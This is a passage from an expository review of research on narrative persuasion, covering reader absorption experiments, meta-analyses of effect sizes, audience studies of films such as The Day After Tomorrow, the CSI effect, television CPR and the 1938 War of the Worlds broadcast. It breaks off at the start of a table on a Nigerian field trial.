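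Readers were not assigned to be absorbed, so their existing beliefs might explain their absorption. Someone who already thought malls were dangerous, for example, might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students who had given their opinions five to nine weeks before reading. Those earlier opinions did not predict how absorbed the students became, and the more absorbed students changed their views more on psychiatric patients and on justice. This makes it less likely that existing beliefs explain the absorption, but it doesn't rule out that more impressionable people both become absorbed in stories and agree with them more easily.

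Absorption was difficult to change directly. In the second experiment, some students had to read as if they were an actor preparing to play Katie's sister, while others had to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader (a child of about nine). Neither instruction reliably changed their absorption scores, and several of the students looking for hard words said they had got caught up in the story and forgotten the task. The actor instructions failed again in the third experiment.

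The fourth experiment, with 258 students, used a less gripping story, and students had to confirm that they had understood their instructions. In the story, a boy and his dog are starving on drifting ice. The boy makes a knife but can't bring himself to kill the dog, and sunlight on the discarded blade attracts a rescue plane. Students then rated statements about loyalty and friendship on a 7-point scale. Those who had read nothing or an unrelated story averaged 4.50, ordinary readers 4.86, and readers looking for hard words 4.65. Looking for hard words therefore reduced the story's effect from 0.36 points to 0.15.

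This is the best evidence in the paper that absorption causes belief change, but it is one result, and looking for hard words reduced absorption but also made readers remember slightly less of the story. When Green and Brock controlled for memory with a true-or-false test, the difference in beliefs was no longer significant (p = .10). The difference remained significant when they used a different measure of understanding.

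Incidental facts seem to behave differently. In Fazio and colleagues' experiment, readers who had to fill in missing letters picked up more of the story's errors. A task that draws attention away from the plot may make a story's moral less persuasive but its incidental facts easier to remember. This is only a guess, because the experiments used different stories and measures, but what protects readers from a story's moral may not protect them from its factual errors.

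Absorption can't be necessary for all belief change, either. Students gave "The Kidnapping", the story used in much of the research on false facts, an average transportation score of about 60. That is well below the score for the murder story and lower even than the score for the version with the clown. "The Kidnapping" still changed readers' beliefs in several experiments.

### Arguing back and siding with characters

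Green and Brock suggest that absorption makes a story more persuasive because readers argue with it less, its events come to feel like personal experience, and readers give more weight to the views of characters they have grown attached to.

Other researchers have worked the first and last of these suggestions into a broader theory, which starts from the elaboration likelihood model. In this account of ordinary persuasion, lasting change comes from thinking hard about a message's arguments. People who recognise an attempt to persuade them often respond by thinking of counterarguments. In 2002, Slater and Rouner extended the model to stories, proposing that people absorbed in the plot and involved with the characters have little wish to argue and little attention left for it. Moyer-Gusé's 2008 account connects this with reactance, the tendency to resist when one feels pushed, which viewers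 don't feel if they don't notice the attempt to persuade them.

Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, list several easily confused kinds of involvement with characters. In identification, a reader takes on a character's point of view. In parasocial interaction, the reader responds to the character more as they would to an acquaintance. A reader may also feel similar to the character. These all differ from absorption in the story, since a viewer can be gripped by a thriller without taking anyone's side.

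An experimenter could separate identification from absorption by writing two versions of the mall murder story with the same events, one from the point of view of Katie's sister and the other from that of the patient's mother. If identification matters, the mother's version should produce less support for restricting patients, even among readers who are equally absorbed. Green and Brock's results don't settle the question. More absorbed readers thought better of Katie in all three experiments, but liking the characters could explain the link between absorption and belief on only one measure, the statement that crime doesn't pay.

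Their evidence about arguing back comes from a task in the second experiment. After answering all the other questions, students went through the murder story again and circled its "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The less absorbed half circled 10.5 passages on average, and the more absorbed half circled 4.1. Students' enjoyment of effortful thinking made no difference.

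Absorption may have made the students less critical, or passages that seemed false may have broken their absorption. Either would produce the same result. Green and Brock also had too few readers to test whether noticing fewer false notes led to the change in beliefs.

The thoughts that students wrote down are also a problem for the theory. Green and Brock had hoped to sort them into thoughts for and against the story's implications, but the students wrote reactions such as "Horrifying" and a worry about how the sister would cope. If hardly anyone argues with a story anyway, absorption can't do much to reduce arguing. The theory may fit messages people want to resist, such as an anti-smoking drama shown to smokers, better than it fits a murder story.

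Oschatz and Marker tried to estimate how much of a story's effect passes through absorption. They combined 14 experiments that compared a story with a non-narrative message, such as a brochure on the same subject, and measured the effects both immediately and later. Immediately afterwards, stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations. Seven of the experiments had used at least some items from Green and Brock's questionnaire. In the statistical model based on these seven, stories increased absorption by 0.21, and absorption had an effect of 0.05 on persuasion. The effect through absorption was therefore about 0.01 (0.21 × 0.05), compared with 0.13 by other routes. Absorption thus explains less than a tenth of stories' small advantage. The model had little statistical power, so the true share could be larger, but the result gives little support to the theory that absorption is the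 main route.

### What a fiction label does

In 1999, Strange and Leung found that a story was as persuasive when they labelled it fiction as when they labelled it news. If readers discounted fiction, the fiction label should have made the story less persuasive. The readers judged who was responsible when pupils drop out of school, and Green and Brock report that the story's effect on these judgements depended on how engaged the readers were.

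Green and Brock varied how the story was labeled in all four of their experiments. Some students read that the murder story came from an Ohio fiction magazine, others that it was a report in a local newspaper. In the third experiment, a third group read that it was a doctor's dream, presented at a conference on dream interpretation. Among all the students, the label had no significant effect on absorption or beliefs, and the story was about as persuasive when labeled a dream as when labeled a news report.

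Many students, however, could not say afterwards whether the story was supposed to be true. In the third experiment, 91 of the 274 got it wrong. Among those who got it right, there were a few differences, most of them showing a stronger effect when the story was presented as true. In the second experiment, for example, students who had read it as a true story were keener on restricting psychiatric patients than those who had read it as fiction. But in the first experiment, the only such difference showed a stronger effect for fiction.

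The fourth experiment dealt with the memory problem by having students circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before they began, then telling them the right answer. Only 11 of 165 later misreported the label, and the label still made no detectable difference to beliefs. This is good evidence that the label has no large effect, but it can't rule out a modest one. With 84 readers in one group and 81 in the other, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.3 standard deviations, nearly as large as the effect of the word hunt.

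A much larger study, *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact* (Hartung, Withers and colleagues, 2017), examined the experience of reading but not persuasion. It recruited Dutch readers online through libraries, reading organisations and similar channels. They were keen, mostly well-educated readers with an average age of 51, rather than the usual undergraduates. Each read one of four short stories, introduced either as fictional or as based on true events. The label did not affect how immersed readers felt, how much they liked the story or, among the 1,742 who completed the last task, how well they remembered its events.

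Earlier experiments had found that people read texts faster and remembered the situations in them better if they thought the texts came from a newspaper rather than a novel. Hartung and colleagues suggest that this was because people associate newspapers with reading for information, whereas readers told only that a story is true still read it as a story.

Busselle and Bilandzic (2008) argue in *Fictionality and perceived realism in experiencing stories* that readers follow a story by building a mental model of its world, its people and the events so far, starting from the assumption that its world works like the real one. Readers can do this while knowing that the characters never existed, but a police officer answering a mobile phone in 1960s East Berlin interrupts them because the phone doesn't fit the model. In their account, such lapses disrupt absorption and make a story less persuasive.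 This would explain why readers reject absurd errors but take so little notice of a label, which doesn't interfere with following the story.

### How large is the effect?

Single experiments with a hundred students give imprecise estimates, so researchers have pooled their results. In *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, Braddock and Dillard (2016) found a correlation of .17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agreed with it, across 37 studies and 7,376 people. For attitudes, the correlation was .19.

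An effect of .17 means that if we picked one person at random from those who had encountered the story and one from those who hadn't, the first would agree more with the story about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 if the story had no effect. This assumes that the two groups are equally large and that opinions follow a bell curve. Most people's position therefore depends far more on other things than on whether they encountered the story, but a film with millions of viewers could still change many minds.

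*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is a newer analysis that covers only film, television, radio and podcasts. It combines 77 randomised comparisons with 24,380 participants, and 63 of those comparisons tested a drama against no message or an unrelated one. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations, which would lower the figure of 60 in 100 to about 57. The effect was 0.32 for beliefs (close to Braddock and Dillard's result), 0.28 for attitudes and 0.21 for behaviour.

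| Setting | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.46 |
| Online | 0.28 | −0.02 to 0.57 |
| Field | 0.11 | −0.08 to 0.30 |

The estimate from field experiments, where people watch or listen in conditions closer to ordinary life, is about a third of the estimate from laboratory experiments. Students in a laboratory have few distractions and usually answer the questions straight afterwards. The 0.24 estimate is therefore probably too high for a film someone watches at home.

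Another reason to think the average is inflated is that Rahmani and colleagues recorded the size of the change without its direction when it was unclear which way a drama should move opinion. A size can't be negative, so even a chance difference counts as persuasion in those cases. How much this inflates the average depends on how many such cases there were.

Publication bias could inflate it too. If journals turn down small studies that find nothing, the small studies they publish will tend to report large effects. Rahmani and colleagues looked for this pattern and found essentially no relation between a study's precision and its result. Oschatz and Marker found no clear sign of it either, though with only 14 experiments their test could easily have missed it. These checks would also miss some kinds of selection, for instance if researchers reported only the outcomes that worked, whatever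 their sample size.

Many of the stories in this wider literature are true, such as patients' accounts of their own illnesses, so an average effect for "narratives" may not hold for fiction. Oschatz and Marker compared fictional and true stories where the original papers specified which they had used. Immediately after reading or viewing, the advantage over a non-narrative message was 0.07 for fictional stories and 0.09 for true ones. At later tests it was 0.08 and 0.11. They report the later difference as statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with estimates only 0.03 apart and intervals that nearly coincide. Only four of the experiments used true stories. Overall, these results provide little evidence that fiction is less persuasive than true stories.

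### Two weeks later

Appel and Richter's *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007) describes an experiment in which readers were more persuaded by a fictional story two weeks after reading it than immediately afterwards.

Psychologists call persuasion that grows with time a sleeper effect. In the classic explanation, people hear a convincing message from a source they distrust, such as a company praising its own product, and at first they discount it. Over the following weeks, they still remember the message but stop connecting it with its source, so they discount it less. With fiction, people would discount the message at first because someone made the story up.

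An absolute sleeper effect is easy to confuse with a relative one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who haven't read a story rate a claim at 4.0 on a 9-point scale, while its readers rate it at 4.5 on the day and 5.0 two weeks later. That effect is absolute, because the readers' belief has risen since they read the story. Now suppose that readers of a story and readers of a leaflet both start at 5.0, and that two weeks later the story's readers are at 4.8 and the leaflet's at 4.3. That effect is only relative, because belief has fallen in both groups, though less among the story's readers. Appel and Richter reported the absolute kind, which is rarer and more surprising.

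The experiments on labels are evidence against the classic explanation. If readers discount a story because it is fiction, calling it fact should make it more persuasive at once, but it barely does, so there is little discount to wear off later. Readers of Appel and Richter's story may have discounted particular claims for some other reason, such as who said them, and later forgotten that reason. Or they may have kept thinking about the story after reading it, a possibility that Oschatz and Marker raise.

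Oschatz and Marker examined whether stories keep their advantage over non-narrative messages. The advantage was 0.14 standard deviations immediately and 0.16 at the later tests, held between a day and six months afterwards. The change was not significant, and they conclude that the advantage persists.

This counts against a relative sleeper effect, in which the gap between the two groups should widen. It neither confirms nor refutes an absolute sleeper effect, because the gap could stay constant if both groups rose, both fell or neither moved. Oschatz and Marker suspect that both fade together.

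Even the persistence of the advantage is less certain than it looks. Oschatz and Marker found that the advantage shrank by 0.002 for each day of delay. They describe this as close to zero, but over two months it adds up to about 0.12, which is most of the advantage. The estimate compares different experiments with different delays, so the decline may reflect some other difference in the longer experiments, but it gives little reason to think the effect is stable over time.

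Rahmani and colleagues compare dramas against no message at all, which comes closer to testing the absolute effect. The average effect was 0.27 in immediate tests and 0.20 after more than a day, but these figures also come mostly from different experiments. Stronger evidence of a decline is their report that almost all the studies that measured both short-term and long-term effects found one, although some effects lasted more than a year.

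Appel and Richter's result therefore looks like an exception. It may be a real one, since they tested claims in a printed story, while Rahmani and colleagues studied films and broadcasts, many of them made to carry a message. But most stories are more likely to have a modest effect that shrinks over time and sometimes lasts for months.

### Stories compared with plain facts

Comparing a story with no message at all is a fairly weak test of its persuasiveness, because a leaflet with the same information might do as well. The reviews disagree slightly about how persuasive stories are, mainly because they make different comparisons.

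In Oschatz and Marker's immediate tests, the story's advantage was 0.17 standard deviations for attitudes, 0.16 for intentions and only 0.02 for beliefs. Stories may therefore be better than a leaflet at changing how people feel about something, but no better at changing what they think is true. The interval for beliefs runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so an advantage as large as the one for attitudes is still just possible.

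Rahmani and colleagues found 14 comparisons between a drama and a non-narrative message with equivalent content. The dramas did somewhat better on average, but the difference was not significant for any type of outcome. Xu (2022) pooled 50 studies comparing narrative evidence with statistics, with 13,113 participants, and found a correlation of .016, indistinguishable from zero. *The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025) reviewed 30 earlier reviews and concluded that narratives have an advantage overall, though the evidence was mixed when they were compared with statistics.

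The cleanest test concerns corrections of misinformation. Science communicators often recommend telling a story because they believe it will be easier to understand and remember and will meet less resistance. Ecker, Butler and Hamby (2020), in *You don't have to tell a story!*, tested this advice in three experiments with 2,279 participants in all. The study was a registered report: the journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data, so publication did not depend on the results.

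In the first experiment, people read invented news reports, one of which blamed a wildfire on arson and later withdrew the claim. The plain correction explained that, according to an investigation, a rotten power pole had fallen and brought down a live line. In the narrative version, a fire chief inspects the scene, finds the rotten pole and works out what happened. In a pilot study, people found the narrative corrections more vivid and more like stories than the plain ones, and about as informative. The second experiment corrected common myths. The third dealt with controversial claims, where stories should help most if they do lower people's resistance. Some participants answered questions immediately and others after two days.

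Ecker and colleagues predicted that the narrative corrections would work better, but they found no such advantage in any of the three experiments. A defender of transportation theory can fairly reply that a few sentences about a fire chief are unlikely to absorb anybody, and that a feature film might work where a paragraph doesn't. But anyone who makes that argument has to give up the popular claim that putting facts in story form makes them more convincing.

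None of these comparisons measure how many people would choose a story over a leaflet, because participants in an experiment watch or read whatever the researcher gives them. At home, far more people choose a drama about a hospital than a lecture on hospital policy. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that this wider audience may be the main advantage of stories. A drama that is no more persuasive per viewer than a lecture will still change more minds if a hundred times as many people watch it, including people who would have switched off the lecture because they disagreed with it.

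## What have commercial films and television dramas done to public belief?

Commercial films and television dramas reach far more people than any experiment, but their effects on belief are harder to measure than those of stories tested in a laboratory, because viewers choose what to watch, partly according to what they already think. The best evidence comes from studies in which researchers decided who would watch. Studies that questioned an audience before and after a showing provide weaker evidence, and those that compared viewers with people who hadn't seen the film provide weaker evidence still. Some famous claims about the power of drama are based on even weaker evidence than these.

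### Films about politics

Nonprofit Quarterly's *Liberals and the Movies Aha Movies Do Alter Political Opinions* describes a study by Todd Adkins, who tested whether mainstream films that touch on health care change political opinions. One was *As Good As It Gets*, a 1997 romantic comedy with a subplot about a mother who can't get proper treatment for her son. Viewers' attitudes moved to the left, and many became more supportive of the Affordable Care Act. Congress passed that law 13 years after the film came out, so viewers can't have taken their opinion of it from the script and must have applied the family's troubles to the law themselves. The study measured support for a policy rather than belief in factual claims.

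Oliver Stone's *JFK* (1991) presents the killing of President Kennedy as a conspiracy that reached into the government. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, Butler, Koopman and Zimbardo surveyed viewers before and after the film and reported in 1995 that it "doubled the level of anger". According to *Moving Pictures?*, a study of films and political attitudes, people who had seen *JFK* were also substantially less inclined to vote or to give money to a political campaign.

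The political scientist Robins cites the same survey as evidence that beliefs about specific political issues changed too. But he thinks films mostly harden and exaggerate what people already believe. Many Americans suspected a conspiracy long before 1991, and those who saw the film may only have become angrier and more certain. Anger also fades, and people who say after a film that they won't vote may still vote when an election comes.

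*Films can have a major influence on how people view government* (Pautz, 2015) reports that many participants changed their views after watching *Argo* and *Zero Dark Thirty*, in which American intelligence officers succeed. Most of these changes were towards greater trust in government. Political films therefore seem able to make people more trusting or more cynical, depending on the story.

### *The Day After Tomorrow*

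At least four research teams surveyed audiences of *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film released in May 2004. In the film, global warming shuts down a North Atlantic current, and a new ice age overtakes the northern hemisphere almost at once. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) classed the shutdown as contested but possible, and the ice age as very improbable or false. The film therefore gave viewers both a real scientific idea and a wild exaggeration of it.

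Reusswig and colleagues recruited people at cinemas in six German cities. Each person filled in one questionnaire before the film and another straight after it, and the researchers matched 1,118 pairs of questionnaires. They asked, among other things, how probable a change in the global climate was.

| Answer (per cent of viewers) | Before the film | After the film |
|---|---|---|
| Very probable | 41.8 | 25.7 |
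| Rather probable | 49.2 | 62.9 |
| Rather improbable | 7.9 | 10.6 |
| Very improbable | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The film's makers wanted to raise awareness of climate change, but viewers left less certain that it would happen. Of the 461 people who had called it "very probable", 247 chose a lower answer afterwards, while 69 others moved up to "very probable". If people had just been answering carelessly, about as many would have moved up to that answer as down from it.

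Reusswig and colleagues suggest that viewers expected slow warming with its worst effects far away, and instead saw New York freeze. Viewers' doubts about that scenario may have spread to climate change in general. Alternatively, after watching Manhattan freeze, they may have taken "climate change" in the question to mean a sudden ice age, and rated that as less likely without changing their minds about warming.

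The share of viewers who thought climate change extremely dangerous for Germany rose from 11.0 to 15.2 per cent after the film, and they left more optimistic that humanity could still do something about it. So the film could make climate change seem both less certain and more serious.

The questionnaires also listed possible results of climate change and asked which were the most dangerous. The share of viewers choosing cold spells was 19.9 percentage points higher after the film, and the share choosing rising seas was 11.2 points higher. Both are prominent in the film. Fewer viewers chose drought, heat or food shortages, which the film leaves out. The film probably changed which dangers came to mind first, much as the ocean story does with "the Atlantic", rather than convincing viewers that drought is harmless.

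The most common choice before and after the film was ozone depletion, which climate change doesn't cause. If the researchers had questioned people only afterwards, they might have blamed the film for a mistake its audience had already made.

Most viewers (79.0 per cent) called the film exaggerated but scientifically grounded, while 11.3 per cent thought it simply showed what climate science had found and 9.8 per cent thought it had nothing to do with reality. The majority view is sensible for the film as a whole, but it doesn't help viewers decide whether to believe in the ocean current, the ice age or both. Among those who gave an example of something they had learned, 19 per cent mentioned the role of ocean currents and 15 per cent mentioned sudden cold or an ice age.

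Reusswig and colleagues admit that they had no control group. This matters less over a single showing than it would over a month, because little besides the film could have changed people's minds. But the first questionnaire may have led people to watch with climate change in mind, and the second recorded only what they thought as they left.

*Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) used the same design with 301 filmgoers in Norwich, England, and found a similar combination. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a 5-point scale, but people's average estimate of how likely they were to experience it in their lifetime fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an 8-point scale. Both changes were small but statistically significant.

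Concern also rose about radioactive waste and the loss of species, which the film is not about. It did not rise significantly for terrorism, AIDS or poverty, so the film seems to have made people think about environmental dangers as a group rather than just leaving them gloomier about everything.

A month later, Lowe and colleagues held discussions with 11 people who had seen the film. One complained of not knowing "exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started". Another had felt concerned afterwards but said the feeling faded as daily life went on. Comments from 11 volunteers can't show how long the change lasted in the whole audience, but they give little reason to expect it to last.

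Another British study, by Andrew Balmford and colleagues at Cambridge, questioned some people before the film and others after it. The Inkstain blog post *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004) reports that those questioned afterwards were more willing to spend money on reducing greenhouse gases but less likely to understand the science. It also notes that participants were dividing an imaginary sum, so their choices cost them nothing. The study still adds to the evidence that the film raised concern while damaging knowledge.

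### Who goes to see a film

In the United States, Anthony Leiserowitz ran a national survey a week before the release of the film *The Day After Tomorrow* and another four weeks later. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) reports that the second survey included extra people who had seen the film, so that he could compare them with people who hadn't. His later account, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, reports that 83 per cent of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 per cent of non-viewers. About 10 per cent of the population had seen the film.

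The film may have caused that 11-point gap, or the people who chose to see it may already have differed from those who didn't. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 people, 100 of whom saw the film.

| | Saw the film | Did not see it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 83 | 648 | 731 |
| Not concerned | 17 | 252 | 269 |

The table would look the same if the film changed nobody's mind but 83 of the 731 concerned people (11.4 per cent) went to see it, compared with 17 of the 269 unconcerned people (6.3 per cent). It wouldn't be surprising if people who worried about the climate were nearly twice as likely to buy a ticket for a film about it. In the German cinemas, 35.9 per cent of the audience gave interest in the climate as a reason for coming.

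Leiserowitz found that viewers still differed from non-viewers after he allowed for demographic and political differences. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, but two people of the same age, education and party can differ greatly in their interest in the climate. His stronger evidence is that viewers were more likely to think global warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or bring on an ice age. Self-selection explains this difference less easily, because worrying about warming gives people no obvious reason to expect an ice age. It remains possible, since keen followers of climate news could have read about the ocean current before the film opened.

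Before-and-after surveys compare each viewer's later answers with their earlier ones, which avoids comparing two different kinds of people. But they still describe only people who chose to see the film. Big Think makes this point about *The Passion of the Christ*, whose audience was already strongly religious and left with stronger faith. The film might have had no effect, or the opposite effect, on people who would never have chosen to see it.

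Another solution is to compare the whole population before and after a film's release, because then it doesn't matter who chose to see it. But the effect averaged over everyone is very small. Even if *The Day After Tomorrow* caused the entire 11-point difference among the 10 per cent who saw it, national concern would rise by only 1.1 points. That is too small to detect in a typical survey of 1,000 people, which has a margin of error of about 3 points. Yet 1.1 per cent of American adults was more than two million people, so Leiserowitz can reasonably describe the possible effect as large.

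### The "CSI effect"

In the early 2000s, American prosecutors began to complain about *CSI: Crime Scene Investigation*, a drama in which forensic scientists solve crimes. They claimed that jurors who watched it expected scientific evidence in every trial and acquitted guilty people when there was none. Many newspapers repeated the claim. Much of the support for this "CSI effect" came from interviews with prosecutors, who had a motive to blame acquittals on television rather than on weak cases.

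The drama could also help prosecutors, if viewers come to trust forensic evidence more than it deserves. The legal scholar Tom Tyler argued in 2006 that it was equally plausible in theory that the drama would help or hurt prosecutors.

Shelton, Kim and Barak (2006), in *A Study of Juror Expectations and Demands Concerning Scientific Evidence*, surveyed 1,027 people summoned for jury duty in Washtenaw County, Michigan, before lawyers had selected any of them for a trial. The survey asked what they watched and what evidence they expected in different kinds of case. It also asked whether they would need scientific evidence to find a defendant guilty. This second question is closer to what worried the prosecutors, because a juror who expects a DNA test and doesn't get one might still convict if three witnesses saw the crime.

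*CSI* viewers had higher expectations for evidence than non-viewers in some kinds of case, but they were not significantly more likely to demand scientific evidence before convicting. Both groups often demanded it in rape cases and in cases that depended on circumstantial evidence. In a later summary, *CSI Effect*, Shelton (2008) concludes that viewers' higher expectations had little, if any, influence on their willingness to convict.

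Washtenaw County is unusual because it contains two large universities and more than half of its residents over 25 had a bachelor's degree, about twice the national share. A second survey, of 1,219 jurors in Wayne County, which includes Detroit, did not support the prosecutors' claim either.

More seriously, these jurors were describing what they would do, without having heard witnesses or debated a verdict with other jurors. Researchers can get somewhat closer to a real trial with mock juries, in which people read about an invented case and decide it. In an early study of this kind, Podlas gave jury-eligible college students a hypothetical case, and her title called the CSI effect a "media myth". But students who watch a lot of crime drama may also differ from other students in their views of the police. A better experiment would assign some people to watch forensic dramas for several weeks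 before judging a case.

Comparing viewers with non-viewers could also miss an effect on both groups. In one week of October 2006, seven of the twenty most-watched programmes in the United States were crime dramas, and three of those were versions of *CSI*. Someone who never watched them could still have picked up the shows' ideas from colleagues or newspaper articles about the CSI effect.

Shelton and colleagues suggest a broader "tech effect", in which people expect more scientific evidence because they see technology improving everywhere, with television only one part of that change. Their finding that viewers and non-viewers made similar demands fits this explanation. But it would also fit if drama had no effect, so we can't tell from the survey how much television contributed.

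Jurors do seem to expect scientific evidence. Dayton Daily News' *Judges, lawyers split on “CSI Effect” on jurors* reports that 58 per cent of jurors expected it in every criminal case. This can be unrealistic, since many crimes leave nothing useful to test. But if the police never sent the laboratory a bloodstain it could easily have tested, a juror has some reason to wonder why. Many researchers therefore accept that jurors want more science while doubting that *CSI* has changed verdicts.

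### Restarting hearts on television

Medical dramas often show doctors using cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), a combination of chest compressions and artificial breathing, to save patients whose hearts have stopped. Each scene can be realistic, because some patients do survive, but together the scenes may mislead viewers about how often CPR works. Even if no character says that most patients recover, a viewer can infer a false success rate from dozens of episodes, each about one invented patient.

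In 1996, Diem, Lantos and Tulsky counted resuscitations in the American programmes *ER*, *Chicago Hope* and *Rescue 911*. *A critical review of the factors leading to cardiopulmonary resuscitation* puts survival to hospital discharge at about 67 per cent in these programmes and consistently below 20 per cent in the medical literature. The count included some real cases, because *Rescue 911* re-enacted actual emergencies. A programme that chooses cases because the patient survived can still mislead viewers about how often resuscitation works.

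Later counts have usually found less exaggeration. *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation in Brazilian medical television shows* found that 43.3 per cent of patients in dramas made from 2014 to 2022 survived a cardiac arrest in hospital, compared with 17.4 per cent of real patients in Brazilian studies. It reports that earlier research on medical shows found survival rates between 19 and 41 per cent. Some of these rates are close to the real ones, which *Evaluating cardiopulmonary resuscitation in “The Pitt”* puts at about 25 per cent after an arrest in hospital and 10 per cent after one elsewhere.

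Dramas seldom follow their patients for long. A patient who wakes up at the end of an episode counts as a survivor on screen, but hospitals count only those who live long enough to go home. Some real survivors also have brain damage, while in the Brazilian dramas 25 of the 26 survivors had a good neurological outcome.

The public certainly overestimates survival after CPR. *Depiction of Resuscitation on Medical Dramas* cites several studies in which ordinary people put the rate above 40 to 50 per cent. It treats television's responsibility for this as a hypothesis, and there is some reason for caution, because outside the 1996 count, people's estimates match or exceed the survival rates in most dramas. A viewer who adopted the rate shown in those programmes would often become less optimistic.

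People might overestimate how often CPR works for other reasons. News reports favour remarkable recoveries, and anyone who takes a first-aid course has a motive to believe that CPR works. To isolate the effect of dramas, researchers could assign one group to watch dramas in which most patients live and another to watch dramas in which most die, and ask both groups to estimate survival before and after several weeks of viewing. Comparing keen viewers with other people would bring back the problem of self-selection, because patients, nurses and people anxious about their health may have their own reasons for watching medical dramas.

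Mistaken beliefs about resuscitation can affect treatment, whatever their source. *Depiction of Resuscitation on Medical Dramas* notes that older patients are less likely to choose resuscitation when given accurate information about its prospects. It also cites a review of 19 studies of medical dramas and health behaviour. About a third of the studies found beneficial effects, 11 per cent found negative ones and the rest were mixed, so they do not support a general claim that these programmes leave viewers worse informed.

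### The Martian panic of 1938

Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds* is probably the most famous example of a drama changing what people believed. The usual story is that the broadcast sent much of the United States into a panic. People often cite it as proof of what fiction can do, although the frightened listeners thought they were hearing news.

Much of the story's authority comes from *The Invasion from Mars*, a 1940 book by the Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril, which estimated that at least a million listeners believed the country was under attack. The Daily Beast's *The War of the Worlds Panic Is a Myth* reports that A. Brad Schwartz, who wrote a history of the broadcast, accuses Cantril of deliberately interviewing too many people who had been frightened and ignoring survey data from listeners who knew that it was fiction. Interviews like these can't be used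 to estimate how many people were fooled, though they can show what the experience was like.

The audience may have been small, too. Freethink reports ratings data in which 2 per cent of 5,000 households were listening. In a population of about 130 million, that would very roughly mean 2.6 million listeners, and Cantril's million would be nearly 40 per cent of them. That is possible, but it would be an extraordinary share of listeners to be confused by a scheduled radio play.

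In *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, Pooley and Socolow (2018) estimate that fewer than 50 Americans were frightened enough by the broadcast to run outside, even on a generous reading of the evidence. They add that nobody knows how many of those people had heard only an anxious phone call from a relative rather than the broadcast itself. The estimate doesn't include anyone who may have believed the broadcast and been terrified but stayed indoors.

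Pooley and Socolow have also argued that almost nobody was fooled. Poynter's *Threatened by radio, newspapers exaggerated War of the Worlds panic* summarises their account, in which newspapers exaggerated the panic because they feared radio as a competitor. Schwartz doubts that motive, because newspaper circulation was rising along with radio's popularity. The critics disagree about why the story spread but agree that there was no mass panic. Some listeners were probably fooled, but the surviving evidence is too poor to say how many.

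### Attention and belief in recent British cases

*Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, which ITV broadcast in January 2024, dramatised a real scandal. The Post Office had prosecuted hundreds of people who ran local branches, using evidence from faulty accounting software called Horizon. The drama's main claim was true and already public. The High Court had found serious faults in Horizon in 2019, and a public inquiry was under way. Within days of the broadcast, the government announced a law to overturn the convictions as a group, and Parliament passed it that May.

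The timing is good evidence that the drama drew attention to the case, but weaker evidence that it changed beliefs, because ministers may have acted on behalf of viewers who already thought the branch managers innocent and now cared much more. Many other viewers presumably first learned of the scandal from the drama. To find out how many, a pollster would have needed to ask the same people before and after the broadcast whether theft or software explained the missing money.

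*Adolescence*, a Netflix drama from March 2025, is about a fictional 13-year-old boy who kills a girl from his school. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, supported making it available to secondary schools. His support shows that he thought it worth discussing, but not what viewers concluded from it. They might rightly conclude that some boys see a lot of misogynistic material online, or wrongly conclude that killings like this one are common. As with resuscitation, one believable case doesn't show how often such things happen.

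*The Crown*, Netflix's series about the British royal family, caused an argument by inventing private conversations for real people. In 2020, Oliver Dowden, then the culture secretary, asked Netflix to label the series as fiction because he feared that younger viewers would mistake its scenes for history. Netflix refused, but later called the series a "fictional dramatisation" in publicity for its fifth season. It would take a survey, rather than Dowden's complaint, to establish whether viewers believed the scenes.

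People seldom mistake the plot details of an ordinary story for facts about the real world, but an invented quarrel between a real queen and a real prime minister is also a claim about history, and few viewers know enough about the pair's private meetings to reject it. A general label, like the general warnings in the classroom experiments, wouldn't help viewers work out which quarrels took place.

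## What do field trials of dramas made to inform show?

Some dramas exist mainly to teach. A radio serial might feature a hero who contracts HIV so that listeners learn about the drugs that treat it, or two feuding villages that make peace so that listeners come to see peacemaking as normal. In *Entertainment-Education and HIV/AIDS Prevention*, Vaughan, Rogers and colleagues (2000) call this entertainment-education, which means using an entertainment programme to increase knowledge about a social issue, improve attitudes and change behaviour. They studied *Twende na Wakati* ("Let's Go with the Times"), a long-running Tanzanian radio soap opera.

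Because the writers set out to convey particular messages, researchers know what to test for. They can also choose at random who watches. Cinema audiences for *The Day After Tomorrow* chose to see it, but if researchers assign viewers at random, those who see a drama and those who don't should differ at the start only by chance. Researchers usually assign whole villages or neighbourhoods, because neighbours talk to one another, and show an unrelated drama in the comparison places. Forty people in one village aren't forty independent cases, because a new clinic there could affect them all, so the number of places matters as well as the number of people.

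### *MTV Shuga* in Nigeria

*MTV Shuga* is a television drama about young Africans, HIV and risky sex. In *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change*, Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera (2019) tested the drama's third season before it was widely available in Nigeria. They randomly assigned 54 of 80 locations in seven south-western towns to screen it. The other 26 screened *Gidi Up*, a Nigerian drama with a similar setting and no educational content.

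In each location, the researchers invited about 64 people aged 18 to 25 to watch eight 22-minute episodes over two weekends, and 78 per cent came at least once. Eight or nine months later, they surveyed 4,986 of the original 5,166 people. Their analysis included invitees who never came, so that differences in who turned up could not distort the comparison. All the participants had attended an earlier film screening that most invitees had skipped, so the results may not apply to young people who dislike such events.

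| Outcome | *Gidi Up* group (per cent) | Difference in the *Shuga* group (points) |
|---|---|---|
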